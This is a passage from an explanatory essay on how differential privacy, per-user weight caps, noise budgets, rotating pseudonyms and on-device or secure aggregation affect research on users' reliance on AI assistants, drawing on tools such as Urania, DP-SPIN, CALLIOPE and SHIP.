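The noise removes much of the detail. In tests on a public set of chats, with the loosest privacy settings, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics found by a version without formal privacy, but with the strictest settings they covered only 8%. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Even the strictest setting wasn't very strict, since its stages add up to an ε of about 5 per conversation. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem.

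Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's assistant. It kept the total ε to at most 0.04 per conversation and excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. This limit also gives light users some protection, because someone with 25 conversations has an ε of 1, whereas someone with 591 would have an ε of about 24. A very small ε per conversation can thus protect most people but not the heaviest users, whom a study of dependence most needs to cover.

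The privacy method also limited what the study could find. Tucker-Ray and colleagues ask whether people change their requests as they gain experience with the tool, but their data include no information about users, not even whether someone had more than one conversation. They also couldn't have people read the conversations to check the model's labels.

A newer Google tool, *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), also protects single documents. It replaces the noisy clustering with noisy keyword counts, from which a language model proposes a hierarchy of topics. As ε shrinks, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, which is better than Urania's sharp loss of coverage. If no keywords survive, the model guesses what people talk about, so its list of topics is perfectly private but isn't evidence about anyone. Cohen and colleagues expect that their method could protect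 people instead of single documents, but they haven't yet tested how useful the results would be.

### Capping what each user adds

Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, does protect whole users. His method, DP-SPIN, from September 2026, starts with a fixed list of themes. It gives each text a total weight of at most 1, divided among a few of those themes. It then adds up each user's weights and caps the result:

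capped weights = *B* × *z* / max(*B*, |*z*|)

Here *z* is the list of a user's weights by theme, |*z*| is their sum, and *B* is the cap. The formula leaves the weights unchanged if they add up to at most *B*. Otherwise, it shrinks them all in the same proportion so that they add up to *B*.

If thirty of the forty chats were about the relationship and ten about finding an apartment, the person's weights would be 30 and 10. With a cap of 1, they are scaled to 0.75 and 0.25. Each person then adds at most 1 to the totals, however much they chat, so Laplace noise of scale *B*/ε = 1/ε protects everything they wrote. Without the cap, the noise would have to be large enough to hide the heaviest user's contribution.

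A cap of 1 also removes the extra weight that heavy users have in a sample of conversations, since someone with 110 conversations now counts about as much as someone with 10. But it also hides how much each person chats. A person who delegated thirty decisions and a person who delegated one would both contribute 1. A higher cap would preserve more of that difference but add more noise. The provider can avoid this trade-off by reducing each history to a yes or no before adding anything up, because nobody can contribute more than 1 to a count of people.

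Fixed themes let researchers compare one period with another. Urania forms new clusters each time it runs, and a cluster from March may have no counterpart in June. Razeghi draws up his themes from separate data, so a theme has the same meaning in every run.

He tested the protection of whole users on Amazon reviews of beauty products and Yelp reviews of restaurants, with themes such as "sensitive skin" and "long wait times". With a cap of 1, DP-SPIN published the ten themes that appeared to have the most weight. When it added noise to every theme and then picked the top ten, those ten had nearly as much true weight as the real top ten at every level of ε he tried. A version that used part of its ε to choose the themes first did worse when ε was small.

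These results are encouraging for common themes, but they are weaker evidence about chats or rare harms. Many reviewers presumably write only a few reviews, whereas a regular user of an assistant can have hundreds of conversations. Razeghi also compared the noisy totals with totals he had already capped, so his score doesn't include any distortion from the cap. In another test, he planted an artificial theme in varying numbers of texts, and DP-SPIN rarely published it when only a few texts contained it. A tool that publishes the ten biggest themes would probably miss a pattern that affects one user in a thousand, so researchers studying disempowerment should request a count of that specific pattern.

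### What the noise costs

Suppose 150 of 100,000 sampled users show a pattern of rising reliance. If the provider publishes a single count for the year with an ε of 1, it needs to add Laplace noise of scale 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published number would be between 147 and 153 about 95% of the time.

That error is tiny compared with the others in such a study. If the 100,000 users are a random sample, the count would vary by about 12 from one sample to another even without noise. A rater that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add about 100 people to the count.

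Weekly tracking requires far more noise. A user who shows the pattern all year adds one to each of the 52 weekly counts, for a total change of 52. To keep the total ε at 1 across all the counts, each needs noise of scale 52, which has a standard deviation of about 74. Even if all 150 people showed the pattern every week, a weekly figure could easily fall anywhere from −6 to 306.

The cost depends on how much one user can change all the published numbers together, not on how many numbers there are:

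| What the provider publishes, with a shared ε of 1 | Most one user can add | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One count for the year | 1 | 1.4 |
| Counts of trajectory types, with one type per user | 1 | 1.4 |
| New cases by week, with each user counted once | 1 | 1.4 |
| Weekly counts, with each user in at most four | 4 | 5.7 |
| Monthly counts | 12 | 17 |
| Weekly counts | 52 | 74 |

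A full table of trajectory types therefore uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count, because each user appears in only one row. Counting only new cases gives some information about timing and uses little of the privacy budget. But 150 new cases a year is about three a week, so noise of 1.4 would be large relative to a weekly count. Quarterly counts, at about 38 each, would be more useful.

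Providers can also reduce the noise by drawing it from a Gaussian distribution, which requires a small δ. If δ is one in a million, this would roughly halve the standard deviation of the noise in the weekly counts, to about 38.

Secret sampling helps more. Suppose the 100,000 users are a sample of 100 million, each selected independently with a 1 in 1,000 chance. To an outsider, any given person is then very likely not in the data. By a standard result, the provider could use an ε of about 7.4 within the sample and still guarantee an ε of 1 to each of the 100 million. The standard deviation of the weekly counts would fall to about 10. But if someone found out that a particular user was in the sample, that user would have only the weaker guarantee.

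Small subgroups are a problem even when the noise is small. If the 150 people were spread evenly over 50 regions, each region would have three, and noise of 1.4 would be almost half the count. Any sensible minimum count for publication would remove all 50 figures. With the noise from weekly tracking, a minimum would also be unreliable, because an empty group would pass a cutoff of 20 about a third of the time.

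Privacy loss also adds up over the years. Ten annual counts, each with an ε of 1, give someone who used the assistant throughout a total ε of 10. A provider that wants to keep publishing these counts indefinitely has to decide how much more privacy loss to allow with each release. It also has to decide what counts as a user, because if each account is treated as a separate user, someone with one account for work and another for home has twice the ε of someone with a single account.

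### What researchers give up

Counting only predefined types misses patterns that nobody thought to look for. In the histories of delusional spirals, one user pasted the same ritual message into chat after chat. Researchers found the ritual by reading that person's history, but a count would have recorded at most a "yes" under rising reliance.

Letting software discover the trajectories wouldn't easily solve this. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that turns conversations into a table of attributes and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. When the tool was used to recover the sequence of topics within each of a set of synthetic conversations, the published table contained too many short sequences and missed the longer ones, even with an ε of 10. So many long sequences are possible that few conversations share any one of them, so the tool must hide each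 one as a rare category.

The same would presumably happen to sequences across a user's chats, which are longer and more varied. A predefined type such as "rising" avoids the problem by putting thousands of different histories in one group. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to represent sequences without making each complete sequence its own category.

Researchers also lose the details that would help them interpret a count. They can't tell from the published figure whether the 150 people were handing over their judgment or mostly planning weddings, and they have no transcripts to quote or check. They could find a pattern in donated histories and then ask a provider how common it is, but the count would still depend on a rater that few outsiders could test on the provider's data.

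Publishing only counts also makes later questions harder to answer. Someone who wonders next year whether the 150 people had also stopped mentioning their friends couldn't find out from the published count. The provider would have to rate the histories again, if it still had them, and use more ε. Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a few extra values at the start, but every extra table adds to the noise or the total ε.

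### Limiting the links inside the provider

Differential privacy protects people from readers of the published figures, but not from the provider. To work out whether someone's reliance rose over three months, the provider still has to link three months of that person's chats. While those links exist, thieves or courts could obtain them. Razeghi's guarantee explicitly assumes a trusted party that holds the data, and Cohen and colleagues warn that their method doesn't remove the risks of storing everyone's data in one place.

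A provider can reduce these risks by linking less, or by doing the linking somewhere else:

| Measure | Changes that researchers can still measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linking within a short window, then deleting the links | Fast ones, such as regret a few days after advice | Misses slow changes |
| Pseudonyms that change every month | Changes within a month | The text itself may reconnect the months |
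| Computing on the user's device | Slow and fast ones, if the device has the whole history | Less accurate raters, and possibly far more noise |

A two-week window would contain about four of the forty chats. It might show the person sending a drafted message and regretting it a few days later, but not the five months between asking about one rude text and moving out. Researchers could compare one window with the next, but they would again be comparing groups of users, so a change in who was using the assistant could look like a change in individual users. Short windows also don't automatically make the published counts more private. A user who is active all year appears in 26 two-week windows, and 26 counts that share an ε of 1 each need noise with a standard deviation of about 37.

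Rotating pseudonyms limit what a stolen research file would reveal. The provider replaces each account name with a random code, and every month it issues new codes and destroys the list that connects them to the old ones. The six ordinary details discussed earlier together narrowed 100 million users to about 100. If those details were spread over several months so that no code had more than two, each code would still match about a million people. But if someone mentions a stepchild, a food allergy and the same quarrel in both March and April, their two codes are fairly easy to link. The provider should also change everyone's code on the same day, because a code that disappears just as another appears probably belongs to the same person.

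On-device computing keeps the linked ratings away from the provider. A program on the user's phone or computer reads the history, works out the trajectory type and sends back only the type. The provider would usually still have the chats, since it needs them to run the assistant, but it would have no research file that ranked its users by dependence. However, a phone can't run as capable a rater as a data center, and the extra rating errors could easily reduce accuracy more than the privacy noise does.

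The amount of noise depends on who adds it. If users don't trust the provider with even a "yes" or "no", each device can randomize its own answer. For an ε of 1, it reports the truth 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. The provider can correct for this on average, but its estimate for 100,000 users has a standard deviation of about 300, twice the 150 people who show the pattern. With 10 million users and 15,000 people showing the pattern, the standard deviation would be about 3,000, which is good enough for a rough estimate.

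Cryptography can avoid most of that loss. In secure aggregation, devices encrypt their answers so that the provider can decrypt only the sum. Each device then adds only a small share of the noise, and the final count can be about as accurate as one from a trusted provider. Cohen and colleagues suggest this general approach, known as secure multi-party computation, as a complement to their own tool.

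Specialized hardware could let a provider keep a capable rater. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier Google system in which a language model summarizes records inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to prevent even the computer's operator from reading the data. The system then publishes only differentially private totals. A provider could rate and link whole histories in the same way, although users would have to trust the hardware and the company's account of what runs on it.
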